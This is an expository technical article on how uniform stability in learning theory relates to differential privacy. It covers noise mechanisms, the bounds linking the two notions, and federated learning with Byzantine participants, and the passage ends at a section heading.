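# Uniform stability and differential privacy: how the two notions are connected

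## What do uniform stability and differential privacy require of an algorithm?

Uniform stability and differential privacy both limit how much the result of an algorithm may depend on any single record in its input dataset. Statistical learning theory uses uniform stability to help prove that a model that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. Differential privacy comes from the study of statistical databases, and it guarantees that publishing an analysis reveals little about any one person in the data. The definitions are so similar that Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, call differential privacy "simply a form of uniform stability for randomized algorithms". That description suits their purposes, but it leaves out some differences between the definitions.

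Stability is the older idea. In 1978 Rogers and Wagner used the average effect of a single example on a classifier to bound the variance of an error estimate for nearest-neighbour rules, where bounds based on the complexity of the model class do not help. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, replaced the average with a worst case, called the result uniform stability, and derived error bounds whose probability of failure falls exponentially. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, asked how much noise a trusted holder of sensitive data must add to its answers. They called their new condition ε-indistinguishability. According to Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of the paper, Michael Schroeder suggested the name differential privacy, and the variant with a second parameter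 δ first appeared in another 2006 paper.

### The learning setting

A record $z$ is an element of some set $Z$. In supervised learning it is a pair $(x, y)$, say an image and its label. A dataset $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $P$ over $Z$. A learning algorithm $A$ maps $S$ to a model $A(S)$, and a loss function $\ell(f, z)$, with values in $[0,1]$, measures how badly a model $f$ does on a record $z$. Two averages of the loss matter:

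$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(A(S), z)], \qquad R_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(A(S), z_i).$$

The population risk $R_P$ is the expected loss on new data, which we cannot compute because $P$ is unknown. The empirical risk $R_S$ is the average loss on the training data. It is easy to compute but tends to underestimate $R_P$, because the algorithm chose the model using the same data. For example, a model that memorises its training set can have $R_S = 0$ and still perform badly on new data. The difference $R_P - R_S$ is called the generalization gap, and the purpose of stability theory is to bound it.

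### Sensitivity and uniform stability

Two datasets of $n$ records are neighbouring, written $S \sim S'$, if they differ in exactly one record. This definition replaces a record, which keeps $n$ fixed and makes the two conditions easiest to compare. The founding papers use slightly different conventions. Bousquet and Elisseeff remove a record, and the journal version of Dwork and colleagues' paper counts adding or removing one person as a single step. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so under the replacement convention Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability parameter can double, and Dwork and colleagues' ε grows by a factor of 2.

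The sensitivity of a real-valued function $f$ of the dataset is the most that one record can move it:

$$\Delta(f) = \max_{S \sim S'} |f(S) - f(S')|.$$

The mean of $n$ numbers in $[0,1]$ has sensitivity $1/n$, while their maximum has sensitivity 1 because changing one number can raise it from 0 to 1.

An algorithm $A$ has uniform stability $\gamma$ with respect to the loss $\ell$ if, for all neighbouring $S, S'$ and every test point $z \in Z$,

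$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \le \gamma.$$

This condition does not involve the distribution $P$. It must hold for every test point in $Z$, including the record that was put in or taken out.

Uniform stability is a bound on sensitivity. For each test point $z$, the loss $f_z(S) = \ell(A(S), z)$ is a real-valued function of the dataset, and the inequality above bounds its sensitivity by $\gamma$. So an algorithm has uniform stability $\gamma$ if and only if every $f_z$ has sensitivity at most $\gamma$, as Feldman and Vondrák note in passing. If we treat the whole loss function $\ell(A(S), \cdot)$ as a single object, stability bounds how far it moves in the supremum norm, the largest difference at any point.

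Uniform stability is a strict requirement because it must hold in the worst case. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new input by copying the label of the closest training point. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) shows that removing one of its $n$ training points changes the loss by at most $1/n$ on average over random data, because each point is the nearest neighbour of, on average, a $1/n$ share of the inputs. But if a test point lies right beside the removed point and the next-closest training point has the opposite label, the loss there jumps from 0 to 1, so the classifier has no uniform stability better than the trivial $\gamma = 1$. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that methods that penalise large models can be uniformly stable. If an algorithm minimises the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda \|f\|^2$, as ridge regression and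 support vector machines do, then under mild conditions $\gamma$ is of order $1/(\lambda n)$.

### Differential privacy

A randomized algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring $S, S'$ and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(S) \in E] \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') \in E].$$

Both datasets are fixed here, so the only randomness comes from the algorithm's own coin flips. The condition is called pure differential privacy when $\delta = 0$ and approximate differential privacy when $\delta > 0$. Since $S$ and $S'$ can be swapped, it limits both how much a probability can rise and how much it can fall. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, an outcome with probability 20% on one dataset has probability between 18.1% and 22.1% on any neighbour.

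Dwork and colleagues illustrate differential privacy with a study of smoking. Suppose an adversary knows that Alice smokes, and a differentially private analysis reveals a strong link between smoking and lung disease. The adversary now thinks Alice is at high risk, but would have reached that view with nearly the same probability if her record had never been in the data. Differential privacy limits what the analysis reveals because of her record, while still allowing it to reveal facts about the population.

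Differential privacy compares probabilities by their ratio because an algorithm can publish people's records even when the difference in probabilities is small. Total variation distance measures the largest such difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Consider an algorithm that publishes each record in full, independently, with probability $p$. Its output distributions on neighbouring datasets are within total variation distance $p$ of each other, but it exposes $pn$ people on average. It fails pure differential privacy for every finite $\varepsilon$, because the new record appears with probability $p$ on one dataset and probability zero on the other. It does satisfy $(0, p)$-differential privacy, which is why $\delta$ should be much smaller than $1/n$. At $\delta = 1/n$, the definition still allows an algorithm that publishes one person's record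 per run on average.

Side by side, the two conditions differ as follows.

| | Uniform stability | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over | neighbouring datasets, test points $z$ | neighbouring datasets, sets of outputs $E$ |
| Objects compared | the losses at $z$ | the probabilities of $E$ |
| Closeness | difference at most $\gamma$ | factor at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$ |
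| Role of the loss function | part of the definition | none |

The second row matters most. Uniform stability requires only that the losses be close, as 0.300 and 0.301 are. Under differential privacy, 0.300 and 0.301 are two different outputs, and only the probability of each one on each dataset matters, regardless of the distance between them.

The two conditions share a limit on how strict they can usefully be. Replacing at most $n$ points, one at a time, turns any dataset into any other, so across all datasets the loss at a test point varies by at most $n\gamma$ and, under pure privacy, the probability of an event varies by at most a factor of $e^{n\varepsilon}$. If $\gamma$ or $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/n$, the algorithm hardly responds to its data. Above that level, privacy researchers treat $\varepsilon$ as a small constant, whereas $\gamma$ normally shrinks as the sample grows.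 Feldman and Vondrák note that for several standard convex learning problems, the best expected error comes with $\gamma$ around $1/\sqrt{n}$.

### How noise produces privacy

Three mechanisms do most of the work in the theory of differential privacy, and each one starts from a bound on sensitivity.

The Laplace mechanism releases

$$f(S) + Y, \qquad Y \sim \mathrm{Lap}(b), \quad b = \Delta(f)/\varepsilon,$$

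where $\mathrm{Lap}(b)$ has density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|y|/b}$. The privacy proof is short. At any output $t$, the densities under $S$ and $S'$ have ratio $\exp\big((|t - f(S')| - |t - f(S)|)/b\big)$. By the triangle inequality this is at most $\exp(|f(S) - f(S')|/b)$, hence at most $\exp(\Delta(f)/b) = e^{\varepsilon}$. The result is pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. For vector-valued $f$ the same argument works with independent noise in each coordinate, if the sensitivity adds up the changes in all coordinates.

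The Gaussian mechanism uses normal noise, and measures the sensitivity $\Delta_2$ of a vector by Euclidean distance:

$$f(S) + N(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\Delta_2(f)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \quad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

Gaussian noise gives $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy with $\delta > 0$, but it cannot give pure differential privacy, because the ratio between the densities of two Gaussians with different means grows without limit in the tails.

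Some outputs are not numbers, and adding noise to them makes no sense. For these McSherry and Talwar devised the exponential mechanism in 2007. Given $m$ candidates with scores $f_1(S), \dots, f_m(S)$, each of sensitivity at most $\Delta$, it picks candidate $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\exp\left(\varepsilon f_j(S)/2\Delta\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \exp\left(\varepsilon f_k(S)/2\Delta\right)}.$$

The exponent contains a 2 because changing one record can change the numerator and the denominator each by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. The choice is therefore $\varepsilon$-differentially private, and the expected score of the chosen candidate is at most $(2\Delta/\varepsilon)\ln m$ below the best score. The mechanism is powerful because this bound grows logarithmically with the number of candidates $m$, so going from a thousand candidates to a million only doubles it.

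Post-processing, which is any later computation $g$ on the output that does not use the data again, preserves differential privacy with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For deterministic $g$, this holds because the event $g(A(S)) \in E$ is the same as the event $A(S) \in g^{-1}(E)$, which the definition already covers. The result for randomized $g$ follows by averaging over its random choices.

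Composition means running several algorithms on the same data, and under differential privacy their parameters add up. If the $i$-th algorithm is $(\varepsilon_i, \delta_i)$-differentially private, then all the outputs together satisfy $(\sum_i \varepsilon_i, \sum_i \delta_i)$-differential privacy, even when an analyst picks each algorithm after seeing the earlier outputs. In the pure case with two algorithms, the probability of outputs $(a, b)$ is the probability of $a$ times the probability of $b$ given $a$. Changing one record changes these two probabilities by factors of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, so their product changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2}$. Two hospitals with overlapping patients can therefore each publish an $\varepsilon$-private study without consulting each other, and a patient of both still has a $2\varepsilon$ guarantee.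 Uniform stability in general has neither property.

### The mean of n bits

Suppose each record is a bit, such as whether a person has a certain disease, and the algorithm outputs the mean $m(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i$. Changing one record changes the mean by at most $1/n$. We can treat $m(S)$ as a model that predicts the same number for everyone, with loss $|m(S) - z|$. The loss at any $z$ then changes by at most $1/n$ between neighbouring datasets, so the algorithm has uniform stability $\gamma = 1/n$ without modification.

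The exact mean of $n$ bits provides no differential privacy, because anyone who knows $n-1$ of the bits can use the mean to compute the remaining one. Adding Laplace noise of scale $1/(\varepsilon n)$ gives $\varepsilon$-differential privacy. The noisy value may fall outside $[0,1]$, but clipping it to that interval is post-processing and preserves the privacy guarantee.

The noise adds little error when $n$ is large. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise has scale 0.001 and standard deviation about 0.0014. The sample mean already has a standard deviation of up to 0.005 around the population mean, and adding the noise raises this maximum to about 0.0052 before any clipping.

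Other private algorithms for the same task are far less accurate. In randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s, each person reports the true bit with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ and the false bit otherwise, and the analyst corrects for the known rate of false reports. This is also $\varepsilon$-private and doesn't require a trusted holder of the data, but the error it adds to the mean is of order $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt{n})$, which is about 0.1 for the same numbers.

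### Why a deterministic algorithm cannot be private

Dwork and colleagues observe that the only deterministic algorithms that satisfy pure differential privacy are constant ones, which ignore the data. The argument extends to every $\delta$ below 1. The plain mean is deterministic and depends on the data, so it is not differentially private for any such $\delta$.

Let $A$ be deterministic and not constant, so that $A(S) \neq A(T)$ for some datasets $S$ and $T$ of size $n$. Change $S$ into $T$ one record at a time, which gives a chain $S = S_0, S_1, \dots, S_k = T$ with $k \le n$ in which each dataset neighbours the next. The output differs between the two ends, so it must change at some step, say between $S_i$ and $S_{i+1}$. Let $E$ contain the single output $A(S_i)$. Then $\Pr[A(S_i) \in E] = 1$ and $\Pr[A(S_{i+1}) \in E] = 0$, and the definition of privacy becomes

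$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta.$$

Hence $\delta \ge 1$, however large $\varepsilon$ is. And at $\delta = 1$ the definition is empty, since every algorithm satisfies it.

Bousquet and Elisseeff encountered the same problem with uniform stability. Suppose a deterministic classifier outputs hard labels and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. When the dataset changes, the loss at a test point either stays the same or changes by 1, so $\gamma$ can only be 0 or 1, and $\gamma = 0$ forces the algorithm to return the same classifier for every dataset. They therefore used a loss with intermediate values. The algorithm produces a real-valued score whose sign is the label, and the loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the score moves from the decision boundary to some margin $\rho$ on the correct side. If the score changes by at most $s$, the loss changes by at most $s/\rho$.

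A deterministic algorithm can be stable in a non-trivial way only because losses can be close without being equal. Differential privacy compares output distributions instead, and a deterministic algorithm's output distribution puts all its weight on one output. Two such distributions are either identical or at total variation distance 1, so a stable deterministic algorithm need not be private. Calling uniform stability the deterministic analogue of differential privacy can still mean that both bound the worst-case effect of one record, and perhaps that they share some consequences, though each consequence has to be checked separately.

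### Stability for randomized algorithms

Bousquet and Elisseeff considered only deterministic algorithms, but private algorithms are randomized. Comparing the two notions therefore requires a version of stability that covers both kinds of algorithm. $A(S, r)$ denotes the output on dataset $S$ with random bits $r$, called the seed. In a neural network, $r$ might hold the initial weights. In stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step on randomly chosen records, $r$ might hold the order of the records.

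One extension averages over the seed before comparing. Elisseeff and colleagues call a randomized algorithm uniformly stable if its expected loss is stable, which for replacement reads

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_r[\ell(A(S, r), z)] - \mathbb{E}_r[\ell(A(S', r), z)]\big| \le \gamma$$

for all neighbouring $S, S'$ and all $z$. This version also rescues classifiers with hard labels, because the expected 0/1 loss is a probability of error and can move by small amounts.

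The other extension fixes the seed $r$, so that the map $S \mapsto A(S, r)$ is a deterministic algorithm. It requires $|\ell(A(S, r), z) - \ell(A(S', r), z)| \le \gamma$ for every $r$, or for all but a small fraction of seeds. Elisseeff and colleagues use the same $r$ on both datasets because a fresh draw would add variation unrelated to the changed record. In bagging, for instance, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data, they keep the same resampled positions and leave the deleted record blank.

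Fixed-seed stability implies expected-loss stability, by averaging over the seed $r$. It can also give error bounds that hold with high probability over both the data and the coin flips, while expected-loss stability directly gives statements about the average over the coin flips. For stochastic gradient descent the difference is small in practice, because, as Feldman and Vondrák (2019) observe in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, the stability for a random seed stays close to its mean under most standard ways of picking the records. The noisy mean of $n$ bits has $\gamma = 1/n$ in both senses, since the same noise shifts both answers equally.

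In general, though, the two versions can differ as much as possible. Let the records be bits, let $r$ be a fair coin flip, and let the algorithm output $z_1$ on heads and the opposite of $z_1$ on tails. The loss is 1 if the output differs from the test bit and 0 if it agrees. The output is a fair coin flip whatever the data, so the expected loss is ½ and $\gamma = 0$ in the expected sense. With the seed fixed, changing $z_1$ flips the output and the loss at every test point, so $\gamma = 1$. The algorithm is perfectly private, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$, as long as the coin stays hidden (anyone who saw both the coin and the output could recover $z_1$). Differential privacy therefore gives no bound on $\gamma$ for a fixed seed, but it does bound $\gamma$ in the expected sense, by $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ when $\delta = 0$.

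## Does differential privacy imply uniform stability?

Differential privacy implies uniform stability, as long as stability refers to the expected loss. If $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private, then for every loss $\ell$ with values in $[0,1]$, all neighbouring $S, S'$ and every test point $z$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S'), z)]\big| \le e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta,$$

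where the expectations are over the algorithm's coin flips. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, call the implication folklore and trace the link between privacy and stability to a conference paper from 2008.

Their proof takes a few lines. Fix $S$, $S'$ and $z$, let $p$ and $p'$ be the densities of $A(S)$ and $A(S')$, and let $E$ be the set of models $f$ with $p(f) \ge p'(f)$. Then

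$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S'), z)] = \int \ell(f, z)\,\big(p(f) - p'(f)\big)\,df \le \int_E \big(p(f) - p'(f)\big)\,df.$$

The inequality holds because models outside $E$ contribute nothing positive to the integral, and inside $E$ the loss is at most 1. The last integral equals $\Pr[A(S) \in E] - \Pr[A(S') \in E]$. By the definition of privacy, this is at most $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)\Pr[A(S') \in E] + \delta$, which is at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$. Swapping $S$ and $S'$ extends the bound to the absolute value. The argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm works or require the loss to be convex or continuous. If losses range over $[0, M]$, the bound is multiplied by $M$.

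### A sharper bound

The last step of the proof is wasteful. It replaces $\Pr[A(S') \in E]$ by 1, but if that probability really were 1, then $\Pr[A(S) \in E]$ could not exceed it and the difference would be zero. To do better, write $a = \Pr[A(S) \in E]$ and $b = \Pr[A(S') \in E]$, and apply the definition of privacy to the complement of $E$ as well:

$$a \le e^{\varepsilon} b + \delta, \qquad 1 - b \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - a) + \delta.$$

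Adding the two inequalities gives $1 + (a - b) \le e^{\varepsilon}\big(1 - (a - b)\big) + 2\delta$, and therefore

$$a - b \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

For pure privacy the bound is $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$, which is about $\varepsilon/2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves the same inequality by considering an attacker who sees the output and guesses whether the data were $S$ or $S'$. Privacy keeps the attacker's two error rates from both being small, and a lower bound on their sum limits how far apart the two output distributions can be.

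They also show that no better bound in terms of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ exists. One algorithm that attains the bound takes a single secret bit, publishes it openly with probability $\delta$, and otherwise applies randomized response. It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private, and its output distributions for the two values of the bit differ by exactly the amount above.

Many private algorithms don't reach that limit. Ghazi and Issa (2023) calculate in *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* that, at the noise level that gives $\varepsilon$-privacy, the Laplace mechanism changes the probability of any event by at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon/2}$.

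| $\varepsilon$ | Simple bound, $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$ | Sharper bound, $\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$ | Laplace mechanism, $1 - e^{-\varepsilon/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

For a loss in $[0,1]$, the expected loss can't change by more than 1, so the simple bound is vacuous once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ it allows a change of 1.72. The sharper bound stays below 1 for every finite $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 0.46, which is still a very weak stability guarantee.

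### Stability for every loss at once

The proof does not depend on the particular loss function, so a private algorithm is stable for all loss functions with the same $\gamma$. This is stronger than uniform stability, which is defined for one fixed loss function.

When $\varepsilon = 0$ the correspondence is exact. The definition of $(0, \gamma)$-privacy reads $\Pr[A(S) \in E] \le \Pr[A(S') \in E] + \gamma$ for every $E$, which means that the two output distributions are within total variation distance $\gamma$. By the argument above, the expected loss is then $\gamma$-stable for every loss in $[0,1]$. Conversely, suppose the expected loss is $\gamma$-stable for every such loss. Given any set of models $E$, choose the loss that equals 1 on $E$ and 0 elsewhere. Its expected value is $\Pr[A(S) \in E]$, so stability for this loss bounds the change in that probability by $\gamma$. The following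 three conditions are therefore the same:

- $A$ is $(0, \gamma)$-differentially private.
- On neighbouring datasets, the output distributions of $A$ are within total variation distance $\gamma$.
- The expected loss of $A$ is uniformly stable with parameter $\gamma$, for every loss in $[0,1]$.

Learning theorists call this condition TV stability, as in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020). Privacy researchers also call it total-variation privacy or additive differential privacy.

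The mean of $n$ bits shows how much $\gamma$ can depend on the choice of loss. With the loss $|m(S) - z|$, the exact mean has $\gamma = 1/n$. Suppose instead that the loss is 1 if the number of ones in the data, $n \cdot m(S)$, is odd and 0 if it is even. Flipping any bit then changes the loss from 0 to 1 or back, so $\gamma = 1$. Nobody would train a model on this loss, but anyone who reads the published mean can compute the parity, or any other function of the mean. A privacy guarantee has to cover all these computations, so it cannot depend on a loss.

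Stability for all losses is also useful when privacy isn't the goal. Kulynych and colleagues show that a TV-stable training algorithm behaves similarly, on average, on training data and new data, as measured by any bounded property, such as the error on a small subgroup or the loss on deliberately distorted inputs. Alabdulmohsin (2016), in *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning*, uses the fact that an algorithm's expected generalization gap vanishes uniformly over all bounded losses exactly when its output becomes nearly independent, in total variation, of a randomly chosen training record. That condition averages over the data, so it is weaker than TV stability, which must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

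### Publishing one random record

Uniform stability does not protect the people in the data, even when it holds for every loss. The earlier algorithm published each record with probability $p$. Consider a variant that draws an index $i$ uniformly from $1, \dots, n$ and publishes only the record $z_i$. Suppose $S$ and $S'$ differ only in record $j$. If both runs draw the same $i$, their outputs differ only when $i = j$, which happens with probability $1/n$. The total variation distance between the output distributions is therefore at most $1/n$, so the algorithm is uniformly stable in expectation with $\gamma = 1/n$ for every loss in $[0,1]$.

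That is excellent stability by the standards of learning theory. Steinke and Zakynthinou remark that revealing a single data point is not a problem for generalization. They measure how well an observer of the output could tell the training records from fresh ones, and on their scale the algorithm reveals one bit out of a possible $n$. But if the records are medical histories, every run publishes one patient's full history, even though each patient's risk is only $1/n$.

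Wang and colleagues use the same effect on a larger scale. Any algorithm run on $\sqrt{n}$ records chosen at random out of $n$ is $(0, 1/\sqrt{n})$-private, because each record is used with probability only $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $\delta$ only had to shrink towards zero, every learnable problem would be "privately" learnable by subsampling. Requiring $\delta$ to fall faster than $1/n$ rules this out.

Pure differential privacy rules out the random-record algorithm, because no finite factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ turns a probability of 0 into $1/n$. The factor also limits how much the probability of a rare output can grow. If an output has probability one in a million on $S$ and $n = 10{,}000$, an additive allowance of $1/n$ lets that probability rise to 101 in a million on $S'$. Under pure privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it can rise to at most 1.105 in a million.

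The ratio of these probabilities measures the strength of the attacker's evidence. Total variation bounds how well an attack works on average. As Ghazi and Issa explain, it governs membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Starting from even odds between two neighbouring datasets at total variation distance $\eta$, an attacker guesses correctly with probability at most $(1 + \eta)/2$. With $\eta = 1/n$, that is barely better than chance. But on the rare run when the random-record algorithm publishes the target's record, the attacker knows the record was in the training data. Pure differential privacy limits the evidence from every output, so no run can shift the attacker's odds by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

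The difference grows when algorithms run repeatedly on the same data. With fresh draws, $k$ runs of the random-record algorithm expose a given person with probability $1 - (1 - 1/n)^k$, or about 63% after $n$ runs. Ghazi and Issa give the same expression, $1 - (1 - \eta)^k$, as the worst case for $k$ algorithms when all we know is that each has total variation at most $\eta$. If we also know $\varepsilon$, we can limit the combined total variation much more. For 100 analyses with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, the sharper bound limits the total variation of each analysis to 0.05. From that figure alone, the combined total variation could be as high as 0.99. Ghazi and Issa's composition theorem, which also uses $\varepsilon$, limits it to about 0.38.

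### Private algorithms that nearly minimize empirical risk

Wang and colleagues used the implication from privacy to stability to study which problems a private algorithm can learn. A learning algorithm is consistent if, as $n$ grows, its expected population risk approaches $R^*$, the lowest risk that any model in the class achieves. They prove that if an algorithm is $\varepsilon(n)$-private, and its expected empirical risk is within $\xi(n)$ of the minimum, then its expected population risk is within

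$$\xi(n) + e^{\varepsilon(n)} - 1$$

of $R^*$. The algorithm is therefore consistent if both $\xi(n)$ and $\varepsilon(n)$ tend to zero.

To see why, split the excess risk into three parts:

$$R_P - R^* = (R_P - R_S) + \Big(R_S - \min_f R_S(f)\Big) + \Big(\min_f R_S(f) - R^*\Big).$$

The expected value of $R_P - R_S$ is at most $\gamma$, because replacing a training record with a fresh one gives a neighbouring dataset and so, by privacy, changes the expected loss by at most $\gamma$. The middle part is at most $\xi(n)$ in expectation by assumption. The last part is at most zero in expectation, because the minimum is taken over a set that includes the best model for the population, whose average loss on the sample has expectation $R^*$.

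Without privacy, an algorithm that nearly minimizes the empirical risk can still fail to learn some learnable problems. To rule this out, one usually proves separately that the model class is simple enough or that the algorithm is stable, but a private algorithm needs no such proof. Wang and colleagues also prove a converse about problems rather than individual algorithms. If any private algorithm learns a problem, then some private algorithm both learns it and nearly minimizes the empirical risk on every dataset.

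Privacy does not make learning easier, however, since every privately learnable problem is also learnable without privacy, and some learnable problems cannot be learned with pure privacy. The standard example, from Chaudhuri and Hsu in 2011, is learning a threshold on $[0,1]$ that separates points labelled 0 from points labelled 1. Choose $K$ disjoint short intervals, and in each one place a dataset of $n$ points whose labels switch from 0 to 1 in the middle. A near-minimizer must place its threshold inside the right interval with probability at least 0.9. But $n$ replacements turn any of these datasets into any other, so on the first dataset a private near-minimizer must also place its threshold in each of the other intervals with probability at least $0.9\,e^{-n\varepsilon}$. With more than $e^{n\varepsilon}$ other intervals, these probabilities add up to more than 0.9 and leave less than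 0.1 for the right one. Since $[0,1]$ can hold any number of disjoint intervals, for every $n$ and $\varepsilon$ there is a dataset on which the private algorithm fails.

### Why a constant ε gives only a constant γ

Neither bound on $\gamma$ includes the sample size $n$. Training at $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $\gamma \le 0.46$ whether there are a thousand records or a billion. Getting $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{n}$ from privacy alone would require $\varepsilon$ of about $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 at $n = 10{,}000$.

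For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the definition of privacy alone cannot give a stability bound that tends to zero as the number of records $n$ grows. Suppose an algorithm publishes the first record, a bit, through randomized response and ignores the rest. It is $\varepsilon$-private for every $n$. If the loss is 1 when the published bit differs from the test bit and 0 otherwise, flipping the first record changes the expected loss by exactly $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$, regardless of $n$.

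Wang and colleagues use subsampling to turn a constant $\varepsilon$ into one that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. If an $\varepsilon$-private algorithm runs on $\sqrt{n}$ records drawn at random from a dataset of $n$, its privacy parameter with respect to the full dataset is at most $\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}(e^{\varepsilon} - e^{-\varepsilon})$. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, this bound is 0.047. But the algorithm then learns from only 100 records, so subsampling is usually a bad way to train a model, even though it is enough to prove that a problem is learnable in principle.

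Analysing the sensitivity of the training algorithm directly often gives a better bound. For example, the noisy mean of $n$ bits has $\gamma = 1/n$ for the loss $|m - z|$, and clipping it to $[0,1]$ cannot make this worse. With $n = 10{,}000$, $\gamma$ is 0.0001, whereas the total variation of the Laplace mechanism at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives 0.049, almost 500 times as much. The direct bound is smaller because it uses two facts that the privacy guarantee leaves out: each record contributes only $1/n$ of the mean, and the loss changes by no more than the mean does. Gradient methods on convex losses benefit similarly, since one record contributes only a small share of each averaged gradient.

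Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, find a similar gap for ensembles, which average an algorithm's output over many altered copies of the data. In bagging without replacement, each copy is a random subset of $m$ of the $n$ records, so a given record appears in a fraction $m/n$ of the subsets. The total variation argument therefore bounds the effect of deleting a record by $m/n$, which is 0.5 for half-size subsets at every sample size. Their bound uses the covariance structure of the resampling and, for half-size subsets, limits the root-mean-square change in the output to about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 0.005 at $n = 10{,}000$.

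Part of this improvement comes from a weaker definition of stability. Barber and Samworth average over which record is deleted, whereas uniform stability considers the worst case. Suppose the base algorithm outputs 1 if its subset contains one particular record and 0 otherwise. Deleting that record lowers the ensemble's output from $m/n$ to 0, so no worst-case guarantee that holds for arbitrary base algorithms can improve on the total variation bound.

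### Privacy noise and malicious participants

The privacy bound and the direct bound both hold, so one can always use the smaller. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) does this in a setting where more noise tightens one bound and loosens the other.

In their setting many participants train a model together without pooling their data. In each round every honest participant computes a gradient on its own records, adds Gaussian noise for privacy, and sends this update to a server. The server follows the protocol but may try to infer private information from what it receives. A minority of the participants are Byzantine, meaning they may send anything, coordinate with each other and see all the messages. To limit the damage they can do, the server averages only a group of updates as large as the number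 of honest participants. It picks the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest.

For smooth convex losses, the direct analysis gives a stability bound proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N} + \sqrt{\kappa}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma}{C}\sqrt{1 + \frac{d}{h}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the total number of honest records, $h$ the number of honest participants, $d$ the number of model parameters, $C$ a bound on the size of a gradient and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how far malicious updates can pull the server's average. When everyone is honest, $\kappa$ is zero and the bound does not depend on the noise, but when some participants are malicious, more noise makes the bound worse.

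The privacy bound, by contrast, falls as the noise grows. Boudou and colleagues use the simple form $e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + \delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\sigma$. The smaller of the two bounds therefore rises with $\sigma$ at first, while privacy is weak, and falls once there is enough noise to make the privacy bound the smaller one. They note that the simple bound is informative only if $\varepsilon \le \ln(2 - \delta)$, a condition they consider hard to meet in practice. The sharper privacy bound would become the smaller of the two at a lower noise level.

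Boudou and colleagues also construct an attack that matches the rising part of the upper bounds, because the bounds alone would not prove that the stability itself rises and falls. The malicious participants first watch the honest updates for several rounds and test whether one particular record is in the data. If they conclude that it is, they start to push the model in a chosen direction. Noise scatters the honest updates more widely, so a malicious update can push harder and still pass as normal. But noise also makes their test less reliable. Once the noise is strong enough to hide the record, their behaviour hardly depends on whether the record is there, and the model becomes stable again.

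Boudou and colleagues ran experiments with seven participants, six of them honest in the main runs, with 200 records per honest participant and noise levels spanning a factor of 256. For logistic regression on synthetic data and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the generalization error first rose with the noise and then fell, as predicted. A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10 images showed a broadly similar pattern, though its loss is not convex and the theory does not cover it. They write that the privacy levels used in practice usually lie in the weak range, where adding noise makes generalization worse.

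## How does added noise turn a stable training algorithm into a private one?

Adding random noise can make a stable deterministic training algorithm private. The amount of noise needed depends on how far one record can move the trained model. For convex losses, this distance also gives the uniform stability bound.

### How far one record moves the model

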